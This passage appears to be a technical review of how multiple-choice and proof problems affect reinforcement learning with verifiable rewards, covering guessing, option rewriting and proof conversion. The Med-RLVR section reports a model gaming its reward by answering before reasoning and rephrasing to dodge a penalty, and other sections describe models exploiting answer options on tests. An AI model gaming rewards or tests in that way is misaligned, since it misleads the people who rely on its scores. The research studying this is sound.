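Working backward from the options is valid mathematics, since it shows that 4 is a solution, but the solver practices checking an answer rather than finding one. Removing the options makes working backward harder but doesn't prevent it, because a solver can still try small whole numbers. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes random guessing from eliminating weak options.

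These shortcuts can change which approach the update reinforces. Suppose the model tries algebra in half of its attempts and gets the right answer in 40% of those. In the other half, it eliminates two options and guesses between the other two. The average reward is then 0.45, and the average advantage is +0.10 for elimination and −0.10 for algebra. Without options, guesses would be right perhaps 1% of the time, and the average advantage for the same algebra would be +0.48.

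This doesn't contradict the proof by Wen and colleagues. Attempts with correct algebra still have a high advantage and those with algebra mistakes a low one. But both begin the same way, and the model can't predict at that point whether it will make a mistake, so on average the update makes the model less likely to start on the algebra. More questions of this kind would strengthen the effect instead of averaging it out.

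### How models use the options in tests

There is good evidence that models use such shortcuts on tests. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on questions from 15 benchmarks, with and without answer options. Two of the benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, consist of mathematics problems. Most of the others test science, general knowledge or everyday reasoning.

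The researchers allowed for lucky guesses. A model that answers 60% of open-ended questions correctly should score 70% with four options, because it would guess a quarter of the remaining 40%. If it scores 90%, the other 20 points must come from something else. Nearly every model scored higher with options than this allowance predicted. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters gained 30 to 40 points from seeing the options before they reasoned, without subtracting anything for guesses. (OpenAI's o3, whose size is not public, can't have gained more than 23, since it scored 77.34% without options.)

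Reasoning models got some questions right with options but wrong without them. Only about 23% of these had the innocent explanation that the model made a small error and then picked the option closest to its result. When models had to reason before they saw the options, their multiple-choice scores were a good guide to their open-ended performance.

In another test, the researchers replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct". In a quarter of four-option questions, this replaced the right answer. Most models scored 2 to 15 points lower, which suggests they had relied partly on seeing the right answer among the options.

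The 30-to-40-point gap probably overstates how much models gain from shortcuts, because part of it may have other causes. Some questions become vague without their options, although the researchers removed questions that obviously referred to the options. They also graded open-ended answers with a rule-based program, and such programs reject some correct answers.

Models can do well on multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options for questions on science and other academic subjects. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on a set of grade-school science questions. Some of the written reasoning relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false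 options or tried to work out the missing question. When they tried to infer a grade-school question, they inferred it correctly in 83% of the cases where they chose the right answer and 9% of the cases where they chose a wrong one.

Balepur and colleagues argue that such success isn't always a flaw, because inferring a question from its options takes knowledge and skill. That is a fair point about tests, but in training the reward is supposed to teach the model to solve the stated problem, and rewarding even a clever inference from the options doesn't do that.

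### Removing the options from mathematics questions

In the Meta study *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) took mathematics and engineering questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test. They kept those whose answers were equations, sets, matrices or similar expressions, and removed the options. They report that scores fell by 10 to 20 points.

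The text gives drops from 69.10 to 62.90 for o3 and from 69.33 to 55.58 for Qwen3-235B, a model from Alibaba. But the results table lists the two lower figures as averages for PrincipiaBench, a new test that combines the SuperGPQA questions with problems from three other sources. The correct comparison uses the SuperGPQA questions alone:

| Model | With options | Without options | Drop | Part that blind guessing would explain |
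|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 69.10 | 57.19 | 11.91 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.33 | 53.74 | 15.59 | 4.6 |

The last column assumes ten options per question, as in the researchers' example. If o3 can solve 57.19% of the questions, guessing on the other 42.81% would add about 4.3 points. Blind guessing therefore explains only about a third of the difference for either model. Elimination and working backward from the options could account for much of the rest. Grading errors could also contribute, because o3 itself judged the open-ended answers.

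The printed example concerns a way of representing a finite group by 2×2 matrices. Qwen3-235B chose correctly when it had answer options, which it used to work out conditions the answer had to meet. Without them, it made a false assumption, overlooked a special case and answered 1, although 2 is also possible. One example can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates how options can help a model reach the right answer despite a gap in its reasoning.

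### What happens when models train on such questions

These test results show that models can use the options, but not that training on multiple-choice questions makes them worse at mathematics. For that, Aggarwal and colleagues ran a separate experiment. They used a language model to write three sets of problems on the same mathematics and physics topics. One set had complex expressions as answers, one had numbers, and one had four, six or ten options. They then trained a separate copy of the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on each set with GRPO:

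| Training answers | PrincipiaBench | SuperGPQA, with options | GPQA-Diamond, with options | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.31 | 20.46 | 18.09 | 12.50 | 10.21 |
| Multiple choice | 24.96 | 34.74 | 29.29 | 17.71 | 19.79 |
| Numbers | 27.34 | 46.10 | 43.50 | 26.98 | 23.75 |
| Complex expressions | 29.66 | 45.53 | 43.56 | 22.71 | 23.96 |

Training on multiple-choice questions helped on every test, as one would expect if lucky guesses slow learning but don't reverse it. But it helped less than either alternative, even on the two multiple-choice tests. The researchers suspect that training rewarded the model for reasoning from the options, though they did not measure this directly.

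Another possible explanation is that the multiple-choice set contains more wrong reference answers. The reference answers came from a vote among eight solutions by another model, and a problem stayed in the set only if enough of them agreed. Even when the solutions are wrong, they can agree more easily on one of four letters than on a long expression. About 350,000 multiple-choice questions passed the filters, compared with 249,000 problems with complex expressions. The three sets also contain different problems, not the same problems in different formats.

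In *Nemotron-CrossThink*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. The model's accuracy fell from 48.3% to 22.0% on MATH-500 and from 40% to 5% on AMC23, a set of competition problems. Most MMLU questions are not about mathematics, so the change of subject may have caused much of the drop. The multiple-choice format alone can't explain it, because training the original model on a different multiple-choice set, also mostly outside mathematics, raised its accuracy on MATH-500 to 54.2% and lowered it on AMC23 only to 35%.

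### Answers without reasoning

Even if lucky guesses average out, the reward gives a model no reason to write out its reasoning when a quick choice works just as well. In the clearest example, *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 medical exam questions, most with more than four options. The reward was 1 for the right letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted response.

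At first, the model learned the required format and reasoned more concisely. Then it began to state the answer at the start of the section meant for reasoning, and that section became much shorter. Later it wrote its reasoning before that section, and finally moved it back into the section, though it still exploited the reward in some responses. The researchers tried to penalize early answers, but the model phrased them in other ways. They saw similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model.

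They suggest that the short list of options allows this shortcut, and note that no one had reported it in mathematics or programming. But they did not train on the same questions without options, so the cause remains uncertain. The model also benefited from training, scoring about 8 points higher on a separate set of health questions than a model fine-tuned on the same training questions and answers.

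*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Bin Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) added a broader penalty. A program subtracts points when the model's reasoning is too similar in meaning to phrases such as "the correct answer is". The paper reports fewer answers without reasoning and good accuracy, again on medical questions.

Models can also stop relying on their reasoning when a problem has no answer options. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 types of puzzles and mathematical tasks. To test whether the written reasoning mattered, they cut the reasoning off at different points and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. On 19 of the 40 tasks, the reasoning mattered less after training than before. On tasks where it hardly mattered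 by the end of training, training the model to answer directly worked about as well or better.

Incorrect rewards may also shorten responses in mathematics. When Zhu and Kang trained a model on wrong reference answers, its responses became 5.2% to 23.9% shorter. But those rewards favored particular wrong answers, so lucky guesses may not have the same effect.

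## Rewriting multiple-choice questions, and the case for keeping the options

Deleting the options from a multiple-choice question makes it much harder to guess the answer, but the remaining question must still have exactly one answer. Big-Math used a language model to rewrite such questions rather than lose so many competition problems. Other researchers argue that well-chosen wrong options, or distractors, are worth keeping.

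### Four steps, with an example

Albalak and colleagues used Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, to rewrite the questions. They illustrate the four steps with a multiple-choice question on the sum of the prime factors of 2010. Its options are (A) 67, (B) 75, (C) 77, (D) 201 and (E) 210.

1. **Extract key information.** The model notes the topic (prime factorization), the details to preserve (the number 2010), a plan for removing the options and the form of the answer (one integer without units).
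2. **Reformulate.** Using these notes, the model writes "Find the sum of the prime factors of 2010" and adds an instruction to answer with a single integer.
3. **Judge.** Another prompt has the model check that the new question doesn't limit the solver to a few answers, that no information has changed, that the answer format is clear and that the question makes sense without the original options.
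4. **Verify.** A final check confirms that the earlier steps produced everything they should have, such as an answer format.

Since 2010 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 67, the answer is 2 + 3 + 5 + 67 = 77, and the reference answer changes from C to 77. A solver who forgets the 2 gets 75 and is wrong in both versions. But a solver who makes an addition error and gets 78 will not find it among the original options, and may well pick 77 because it is closest. The rewritten question has no options to reveal the error.

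This question is easy to rewrite partly because 2010 has no repeated prime factor. For 2012 = 2 × 2 × 503, the sum of the prime factors could be 505 or 507, depending on whether the 2 counts twice. The options would probably show which sum was meant, so a rewriter who removed them would have to add "distinct" or "counted with multiplicity".

### How many questions remained

| Stage | Questions | Share of the previous stage |
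|---|---|---|
| Matched the multiple-choice filters | 117,018 | |
| Passed the judgment and verification | 88,983 | 76% |
| Passed the solve-rate filter | 48,698 | 55% |
| Passed Big-Math's other filters | 47,010 | 97% |

About 40% of the questions therefore ended up in the collection, as a subset called Big-Math-Reformulated. Some of the others were never multiple choice, and the rewriting prompt includes an instruction to leave those unchanged.

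The solve-rate filter removed the most problems. Llama-3.1-8B attempted each rewritten problem eight times and the 405B model three times. A problem stayed only if at least one attempt matched the reference answer and the 8B model failed at least once. The filter catches many faulty rewrites, because a correct solver can't match a wrong reference answer. It also removes sound problems that are too easy or too hard, and Albalak and colleagues don't say how many of the 40,285 removed problems fall into each group.

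Rewriting recovered 71% of the flagged olympiad questions and 63% of those from a set of American competitions, but only 36% of those from Chinese school exams. The exam questions may have been too easy, or more of them may have depended on their options. Only 78 of the American set's 4,070 problems had survived in their original form, and rewriting added 1,878.

### Rewrites that fail

One failed rewrite starts from two different positive numbers x₁ and x₂ and a number a between 0 and 1. The question defines

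y₁ = (x₁ + ax₂)/(1 + a) and y₂ = (x₂ + ax₁)/(1 + a)

and asks how x₁x₂ compares with y₁y₂. The options are greater, equal, less, or impossible to determine. The rewriter removed the lettered options but told the solver to answer with >, < or =. The judging step rejected this because it was still multiple choice, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

A better rewrite would ask for y₁y₂ − x₁x₂ in terms of x₁, x₂ and a. The answer is a(x₁ − x₂)²/(1 + a)², which is always positive, so it also answers the original question of which product is larger. But Big-Math's prompt requires the rewritten question to keep the original answer, which rules out this rewrite.

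Some of the example rewrites in the judging prompt have faults. One original question asks which option is a root of x² − x − 6 = 0, but the options include both roots, −2 and 3. The recommended rewrite asks for all real roots. If the stored answer is still a single option, a checker will reject any answer that correctly gives both.

Another example concerns a triangle in a semicircle of radius r, where s is the sum of the two shorter sides. The recommended rewrite asks for the largest possible s² and then for a proof that s² ≤ 8r². The second request gives away the answer, and the checker can't assess a proof. A third example asks what type of curve contains all points ((t + 1)/t, (t − 1)/t). The rewrite no longer lists the possible curves, but "line" is still an easy guess. Asking for y in terms of x would make the answer 2 − x without revealing that the curve is a line.

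### Questions that depend on their options

Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find questions that would still have one clear answer if the options were removed. The model selected only 48.9% of a sample from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. For MMMU, a college-level test with images, the share was 44.1%.

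The unsuitable questions were mainly of four kinds:

- questions that refer to the options, such as "Which of the following is true?"
- unfinished sentences that an option completes
- questions of opinion
- questions with several correct answers, only one of which is among the options

Sometimes a rewriter can drop the options and ask for a related quantity. One question in Big-Math's judging prompt asks which of several lengths can't be made by joining strips of wood 0.7 and 0.8 meters long, but the list of lengths is missing. Without it, 0.9 and 1.0 meters are both correct. Asking for the longest multiple of 0.1 meters that can't be made gives a single answer, 4.1 meters, but that question is harder than testing a few given lengths.

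Another approach is to turn the options into new questions. *FEVO* (2025) describes this for finance questions, where one original can produce several open-ended ones. Suppose a mathematics question asks which statement about f(x) = x³ − 3x is true, and the options mention its number of real zeros and the x-coordinate of its local maximum. These could become two questions, with the answers 3 and −1. Each new question needs its own reference answer, because the original answer only identifies the true statement.

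Developers who drop every unsuitable question can lose most of their material. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, started with 192,000 medical exam questions and ended with 40,000 open-ended ones. They removed questions that were short or easy, that asked for the incorrect option, or that might have more than one answer. Because diseases and drugs often have several names, the researchers also needed a language model to check answers.

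### Sorting questions by type of answer

Liu and colleagues developed ReVeL, a method that keeps more questions by treating each type of answer differently. They built it for vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

| Type of answer | How ReVeL rewrites the question | How it checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number | asks for the value in a stated unit and format | rules |
| Keyword, such as a name or date | removes the options and stores accepted synonyms | rules |
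| Depends on the options | asks for "true" or "false" for each option | rules |
| Short description | asks a direct question | language model |

Rules could check about 72% to 96% of the questions in four tests. Combining rules with a language model judged 98.5% of 600 sampled responses correctly, compared with 97.3% for a language model alone.

Multiple-choice options can hide an error in a question, as in one of ReVeL's numerical examples. It asks for a refrigerator's coefficient of performance (the cooling load divided by the power it uses) and the power needed for a load of 150 kW. The options are 4.07 and 31.8 kW, 4.97 and 33.8 kW, and 4.87 and 30.8 kW. The two numbers must multiply to 150, and only the last pair does, so a solver can choose correctly without any thermodynamics. But the question gives the temperature of the evaporator, the cold part of the machine, as 212°C, presumably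 a misprint for −12°C. The rewritten version keeps this error and removes the options, which leaves a solver little chance of finding the intended answer.

The true-or-false format is also vulnerable to guessing. If the original question had one correct option, exactly one of the five statements is true. A model that learns this pattern can guess correctly 20% of the time, compared with 3% for a blind guess among all 32 combinations of answers. The models that Liu and colleagues tested didn't seem to use the pattern, since they marked more than one statement as true in 63% to 86% of their wrong answers. But training could teach them to use it, because it would earn them more rewards.

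### Training on the rewritten questions

Liu and colleagues trained two vision-language models with GRPO on about 5,000 questions, in either the original or the rewritten form. They then averaged the accuracy on four tests, with and without options:

| Model | Training questions | Tests with options | Tests without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | none | 36.6 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | multiple choice | 40.5 | 19.7 |
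| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | rewritten | 40.7 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | none | 43.7 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | multiple choice | 47.8 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | rewritten | 46.8 | 34.0 |

The paper highlights a gain of about six points on open-ended questions over the untrained models. The gain over multiple-choice training is 8 to 9 points, because multiple-choice training made the models worse at open-ended questions. Multiple-choice training did not have that effect in the mathematics experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues.

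Part of the gain may come from practice with the format, since ReVeL also produced the open-ended tests. The smaller model gained 12.9 points over its untrained version on EMMA, a science test where half the questions became true-or-false lists, but only 4 to 5 points on the other three tests.

Adding ordinary open-ended questions to the multiple-choice set raised the larger model's open-ended accuracy from 24.7 to 29.5.

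### The case for good distractors

Guo and colleagues argue that rewriting throws away useful information. Experts write distractors to match common misconceptions, so a model with a misconception will choose the wrong option and get no reward. Rewriting can also change a question's meaning by accident.

They express the chance that an attempt with flawed reasoning still earns a reward as

(1 − λ)s + λ/n

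where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of blind guessing, and s is the chance of ending up at the right option when the model follows its flawed reasoning instead of guessing. More options reduce the second term, and stronger distractors reduce the first. For example, let λ be 0.4. Two options with a strong distractor (s = 0.2) give 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32, while ten options with weak distractors (s = 0.5) give 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34. By this measure, one good distractor can be as useful as nine poor ones.

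To test this, the researchers took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and set aside 1,413 for testing. They made versions with fewer options by removing distractors. They measured a distractor's strength by how often a model chose it when it answered wrongly. These are the results on the ten-option test:

| Training questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
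| Ten options | 58.61 | 50.07 |
| Two options, strongest distractor | 53.22 | 46.98 |
| Two options, random distractor | 52.44 | 46.66 |
| Two options, weakest distractor | 49.36 | 39.87 |

(Each model chose its own strongest and weakest distractors.)

Training with ten options looks much better here, but training with two works better on a two-option test. On that test, Llama scored 80.27 after training with two random options and 76.98 after training with ten, while Qwen scored 77.61 with two and 68.68 with ten. Guo and colleagues conclude that matching the number of options in training and testing matters more than having many options. Models trained on two options also chose A and B too often when they had ten to choose from.

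Lucky answers were more common when there were fewer options. In a sample of responses that a language model judged and people then checked, 24.1% had the right answer but flawed reasoning when there were two options, compared with 9.5% when there were ten.

The results on distractor strength mainly show that weak distractors do harm. Using the strongest distractor instead of a random one raised scores by less than a point, while using the weakest lowered them by 3 to 7 points. Lucky guesses may not be the only reason. With weak distractors, the models soon answered many questions correctly in every attempt, and a group of attempts that are all correct has no effect on the update.

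### Improving the distractors

Guo and colleagues then developed a way to strengthen distractors, called iterative distractor curation, and tried it on about 10,000 four-option medical questions:

1. The model to be trained answers each question several times, and distractors that it never chooses are discarded.
2. Another model writes replacements, which stay if they mislead the first model at least once.
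3. Once there are enough, a new distractor replaces the weakest one if it misleads the model more often.

The process runs for seven rounds and takes about an hour and a half, compared with 18 to 20 hours for the training. A separate check removes distractors that are actually correct. In a sample of 5,000 questions, the writing model produced at least one correct distractor for 4.4% of the questions, such as "thiamine" when the answer was vitamin B1. A mathematical version would need to catch equivalent expressions in the same way.

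The researchers compared this method with three ways of removing the options, using the average score on five medical tests:

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.39 | 48.63 |
| Original options | 40.89 | 49.45 |
| Options deleted from every question | 40.83 | 50.46 |
| Options deleted, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.89 | 50.91 |
| Rewritten by a language model | 40.36 | 50.49 |
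| Improved distractors | 42.62 | 51.90 |

The headline gains of 3.23 and 3.27 points are relative to the untrained models. The gains are 1.73 and 2.45 points over the original options, and 1.73 and 0.99 points over the best way of removing the options. For Llama, all three ways of removing the options beat the original questions, which weakens the argument that expert-written distractors are valuable in themselves. The advantage came from distractors chosen to mislead the particular model.

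Four of the five tests are also multiple choice, which favors training with options. On the fifth, which has short answers, improved distractors came first for Qwen but last for Llama, slightly below the untrained model. The paper also reports three repeated runs, but their scores for the original options nearly equal those of the untrained models in the main results, so it is unclear how stable the gain over the original options is. A smaller experiment on law questions found a gain of 2.73 points over the original options, averaged over three runs.

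The argument for distractors seems weaker in mathematics than in medicine. A solver who forgets the factor 2 when summing the prime factors of 2010 gets 75, and earns no reward whether 75 is a listed option or the question is open-ended. A good distractor mostly makes a multiple-choice question behave more like an open-ended one. In medicine it could add more, because it can make a model compare two similar diseases when it would otherwise have considered only one.

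### Turning open tasks into multiple choice

Some tasks, such as writing a story, have no reference answer. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) turned such tasks into about 20,000 questions with two options each. The model receives a request and two responses in random order, reasons about them and picks the better one. A program checks its choice against an existing preference label.

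Training on these questions alone made the model's responses very short, so the researchers added a small amount of training with a reward model, a network that scores responses according to learned preferences. Over seven tests of writing, conversation and following instructions, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 40.76 with the combined training, compared with 37.47 with the reward model only. When both methods used prompts from the same source, the gain fell from 3.29 points to 1.75. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model gained 2.30 points, and a model without built-in reasoning gained 0.50.

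The preference labels alone don't seem to explain the improvement. Training the 14-billion-parameter model directly to favor the preferred responses gave an average of only 33.77. But the reward model may still be necessary. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training with a checker left the quality of open-ended responses low, whichever prompts the researchers used, while a reward model improved it. That study did not test choices between two responses.

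Lucky guesses are a bigger problem with two options than in an ordinary multiple-choice question. If 10% of attempts have sound reasoning and the rest are random guesses, only 18% of the rewarded attempts have sound reasoning. Zhang and colleagues removed questions that the model answered correctly more than 85% of the time, but this filter keeps questions on which the model only guesses, because it gets those right about 50% of the time.

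Blind guesses should mostly cancel out over many questions, but shortcuts that work more than half the time will not. For example, if people tend to prefer longer responses, a model can earn rewards by choosing the longer one. Using four responses instead of two would halve the rate of lucky guesses to 25%. Showing each pair in both orders, and rewarding the model only if it chooses correctly both times, would have the same effect and would also prevent it from earning rewards by always choosing the first response. Neither change would stop a model from choosing by length.

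### Rewrite, keep or drop

For a mathematics collection, the evidence supports trying these steps in order:

1. Cover the options. If the question still has exactly one answer that a program can check, delete them and store the value instead of the letter. The question about 2010 passes this test.
2. Otherwise, look for a number or expression that the solver would need anyway, and ask for that. This works for the comparison of x₁x₂ with y₁y₂. The new question needs a newly computed reference answer.
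3. If there is no such quantity, keep the options only if the question would be hard to replace and its distractors are strong. The model being trained should sometimes choose a wrong option, but its solve rate should be well above 1/n, since a rate near 1/n may be pure guessing. Such questions should make up only a small part of the set. Chen and colleagues, for example, added 4,000 questions with options to their 40,000 open-ended ones.
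4. Drop the rest.

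## Proof problems: dropping them, converting them or grading the proof

A stored proof can't serve as a reference answer, since correct proofs of the same theorem can look very different. Comparing only the last lines doesn't help, because an incorrect proof ends with the same claim as a correct one.

Most RLVR recipes drop proof problems, which discards a lot of hard material. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) contrasts the AIME, which requires only a number, with the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which requires a complete proof. To keep proof problems, developers can convert them into short-answer questions, as NVIDIA's researchers did for OpenMathReasoning, or find a way to grade the proofs.

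### An inequality before and after conversion

Consider this task: "Prove that a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + bc + ca for all real numbers a, b and c." The usual proof doubles the difference between the two sides and regroups it:

2(a² + b² + c²) − 2(ab + bc + ca) = (a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c − a)²

Squares are never negative, so the inequality holds.

A rewriter can turn this into a question about the best constant: "Find the largest k such that a² + b² + c² ≥ k(ab + bc + ca) for all real numbers a, b and c." The reference answer is 1, and a complete solution has two steps:

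1. Setting a = b = c = 1 gives 3 ≥ 3k, so k can't be larger than 1.
2. The value k = 1 works for all real numbers. This is the original inequality, and it needs the proof above.

The checker tests only the answer, so a solver who tries a = b = c, gets 1 and stops there receives the full reward. The converted problem keeps the task of finding where the two sides are equal, which often suggests how to prove an inequality, but drops the proof itself.

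Converting a proof problem can make a hard task trivial. One problem in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* is to prove that √a + √b + √c ≥ 3√3(ab + bc + ca) for positive a, b and c with a + b + c = 1. This is easy by competition standards, but none of the models tested in 2025 earned even partial credit. If the task were to find the largest constant k that could replace 3√3, a model could get the right answer in one line by setting a = b = c = 1/3, which gives √3 ≥ k/3.

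A rewriter can make guessing harder by choosing an inequality whose two sides are not equal at a = b = c. One such problem is to find the largest k such that a² + b² + c² ≥ k(ab + bc) for all real numbers a, b and c. Setting a = b = c gives k ≤ 3/2, but 3/2 is too large. Setting a = c = 1 and b = √2 gives 4 ≥ 2√2 k, so k ≤ √2, and √2 is the correct answer. A solver can still find 1.414 by numerical search and recognize it as √2, so this version doesn't require a proof either.

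Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) converted inequalities on a larger scale in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*. Language models rewrote proof problems from two advanced textbooks, and experts reviewed the results. The dataset, IneqMath, has 1,252 training problems. In half of them the solver must find the best constant, and in the rest the solver must choose which relation holds between two expressions, from six options such as ≥, < and "none of the above". In the second form, the inequality above would become a choice of the relation between a² + b² + c² and ab + bc + ca. Trying (1, 2, 3) gives 14 and 11, and (1, 1, 1) gives 3 and 3, so two trials are enough to choose ≥.

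### Getting an answer out of other proofs

Some proof problems already contain a value. One geometry problem asks for a proof that an angle is 45°. For IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 short-answer problems, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* changed the problem to ask for a third of the angle in degrees, so the answer is 15. A solver can calculate this with coordinates, without finding the geometric argument.

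Other problems claim that a quantity is at least some number, and the new question can ask for the smallest possible value. In a 2023 olympiad problem, x₁, …, x₂₀₂₃ are different positive numbers, and

aₙ = √((x₁ + … + xₙ)(1/x₁ + … + 1/xₙ))

is an integer for every n. The task is to prove that a₂₀₂₃ ≥ 3034. The converted question would ask for the smallest possible a₂₀₂₃.

The rewriter must then check that some choice of numbers reaches the bound, which the original task did not require. "Prove that x + 4/x ≥ 3 for all positive x" is a valid proof problem, but the smallest value of x + 4/x is 4, so storing 3 as the answer would mark every correct answer wrong. In the olympiad problem, the same argument for three numbers gives a₃ ≥ 4. The numbers 1, (7 + 3√5)/2 and (3 + √5)/2 reach this bound, with a₁ = 1, a₂ = 3 and a₃ = 4. The rewriter would need a similar check for all 2,023 numbers before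 storing 3034.

A rewriter can also ask for the value in a missing step. *RIMO* (Chen, Qin and Shu, 2025) splits 456 olympiad proofs, including this one, into up to four smaller problems each. In the first part of this one, the solver must show that if the sequence aₙ rises by 1, it must rise by at least 2 at the next step. *RIMO* keeps this as a proof, but a converted version could ask for the smallest possible value of aₙ₊₂ − aₙ. The answer is 3, and the rest of the proof follows from it, since 1 + 1011 × 3 = 3034. This question tests the main idea of the proof, but a solver can find the 3 by computing only the first three terms.

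If a problem requires finding all objects of some kind, it can be rewritten to require only their number. In one IMO-AnswerBench problem, the solver must find all integers m with a certain divisibility property, which are the odd numbers and the powers of 2. In the rewritten version, the solver must count such m from 2 to 2000, and the answer is 999 + 10 = 1009. A solver who overlooks the powers of 2 will get this wrong, but one who tests small cases and guesses the pattern can still get it right. For a problem whose answer is a list of 2,025 integers, the researchers ask for the sum of the list, 4,151,879,777, which would be very hard to guess.

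Existence problems are harder to convert well. One asks whether some positive integer n equals

((a + b)(b + c)(c + a) + a + b + c) / abc

for infinitely many triples of integers. The answer is yes, which is easy to guess, so the researchers changed the denominator to 4abc and asked for the smallest such n, with distinct positive a, b and c. They argue that this keeps the difficulty and prevents guessing. But (a + b)(b + c)(c + a) is always at least 8abc, so the new fraction is greater than 2 and the first candidate is 3. That is also the stored answer. A solver can stop there without showing that any triple works, let alone infinitely many.

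Chen and colleagues converted 335 IMO problems so that every answer is a single integer. For instance, a proof that several circles meet at one point can become a question about how many points they share. This makes 1 an obvious guess, and 96 of the 335 answers are 0 or 1. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, got 67% of those 96 right. Its overall score was 37%, so it got about 25% of the other 239 right.

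The conversions can also introduce errors. One conversion that Chen and colleagues print as an example has the wrong stored answer. It concerns an n × n table in which the entry in row i and column j is ij/(n + 1), rounded down. The entries add up to n²(n − 1)/4 exactly when n + 1 is prime. The new question asks for the smallest n ≥ 1 that has this property and is not itself prime, and the stored answer is 4. The correct answer is 1, because the table then has a single entry, 0, the formula also gives 0, and 1 is not prime. In training, the checker would reject this correct answer.

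### Asking whether a statement is true

Many theorems contain no value that a problem could ask for. *DeepTheorem* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a conversion that works for almost any statement. A language model writes altered versions of each theorem, some that must be true if the original is true and some that must be false. For example, if a theorem concludes that x > 1, then x > 0 is also true and x < 1 is false. The model being trained writes an argument and ends with "proved" or "disproved", and the reward depends only on that last word.

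The researchers built the training set from problems in three public collections. They removed about 199,000 that overlapped with tests, which left 2.6 million. Checks on the statements and their proofs reduced these to 1.08 million, and keeping only difficult problems with a single claim left 121,000. Adding the altered versions brought the set to 242,000 statements.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 64 attempts per statement. The test used competition theorems, each in about three versions, and a model had to judge every version of a theorem correctly to get credit. Random guessing would score between 11% and 17%. GPT-4o also graded the written arguments:

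| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | All verdicts right | Quality of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the written proofs | 32.87 | 25.20 |
| Rewarding the verdict | 47.22 | 34.04 |

Rewarding the verdict worked better on both measures, although the quality score partly depends on whether the conclusion is right. The gap between the columns suggests that many correct verdicts came with poor arguments.

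Altered statements can also be much easier than the originals. In a well-known olympiad problem, P is a polynomial of degree n > 1 with integer coefficients, and Q applies P k times. The task is to prove that at most n integers satisfy Q(x) = x. Zhang and colleagues print a response to the altered claim that more than n integers do. One counterexample disproves this claim. If P(x) = x² + 1, each application of P gives a larger number, so no integer satisfies Q(x) = x. Proving the original statement requires an argument that covers every such polynomial.

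The printed response attempts the general argument instead of giving a counterexample. It relies on the claim that at most n integers eventually lead to a repeating sequence when P is applied repeatedly. This is false for P(x) = x² − 2, where n = 2 but all five integers from −2 to 2 do so. The verdict, "disproved", is right, so the response would earn a full reward in training. Zhang and colleagues call the response a clear and correct disproof, which shows that a plausible argument can mislead a reader who knows its conclusion is true.

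### How often a right answer comes without a proof

Sheng and colleagues measured this on 200 new inequality problems, which olympiad medalists had written in the same two formats. One language model judged the final answer, and four others each checked the reasoning for one type of mistake. A solution counted as fully correct only if it passed all five checks.

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound reasoning |
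|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% |
| Average of all models tested | 43.0% | 5.0% |

The most common fault was a gap in the logic, which the judges found in 85% of solutions on average. In about 60%, the model drew a general conclusion from a few examples, like a solver who checks only the case a = b = c. The judges also make mistakes. The one that looked for calculation errors agreed with human experts only 71% of the time, so some of the failed solutions were probably sound. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may write better proofs. The table also shows that a model can have more right answers than another but far fewer sound solutions. If a developer trained a model on these questions with a reward based on the final answer, most of the rewarded attempts would contain unsound reasoning.

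*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* describes a similar failure by o3. The task was to find every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. The model assumed that g was linear, found g(x) = 5x and declared it the only solution. The answer is right, but the model never considered nonlinear functions.

### Training a model to grade proofs

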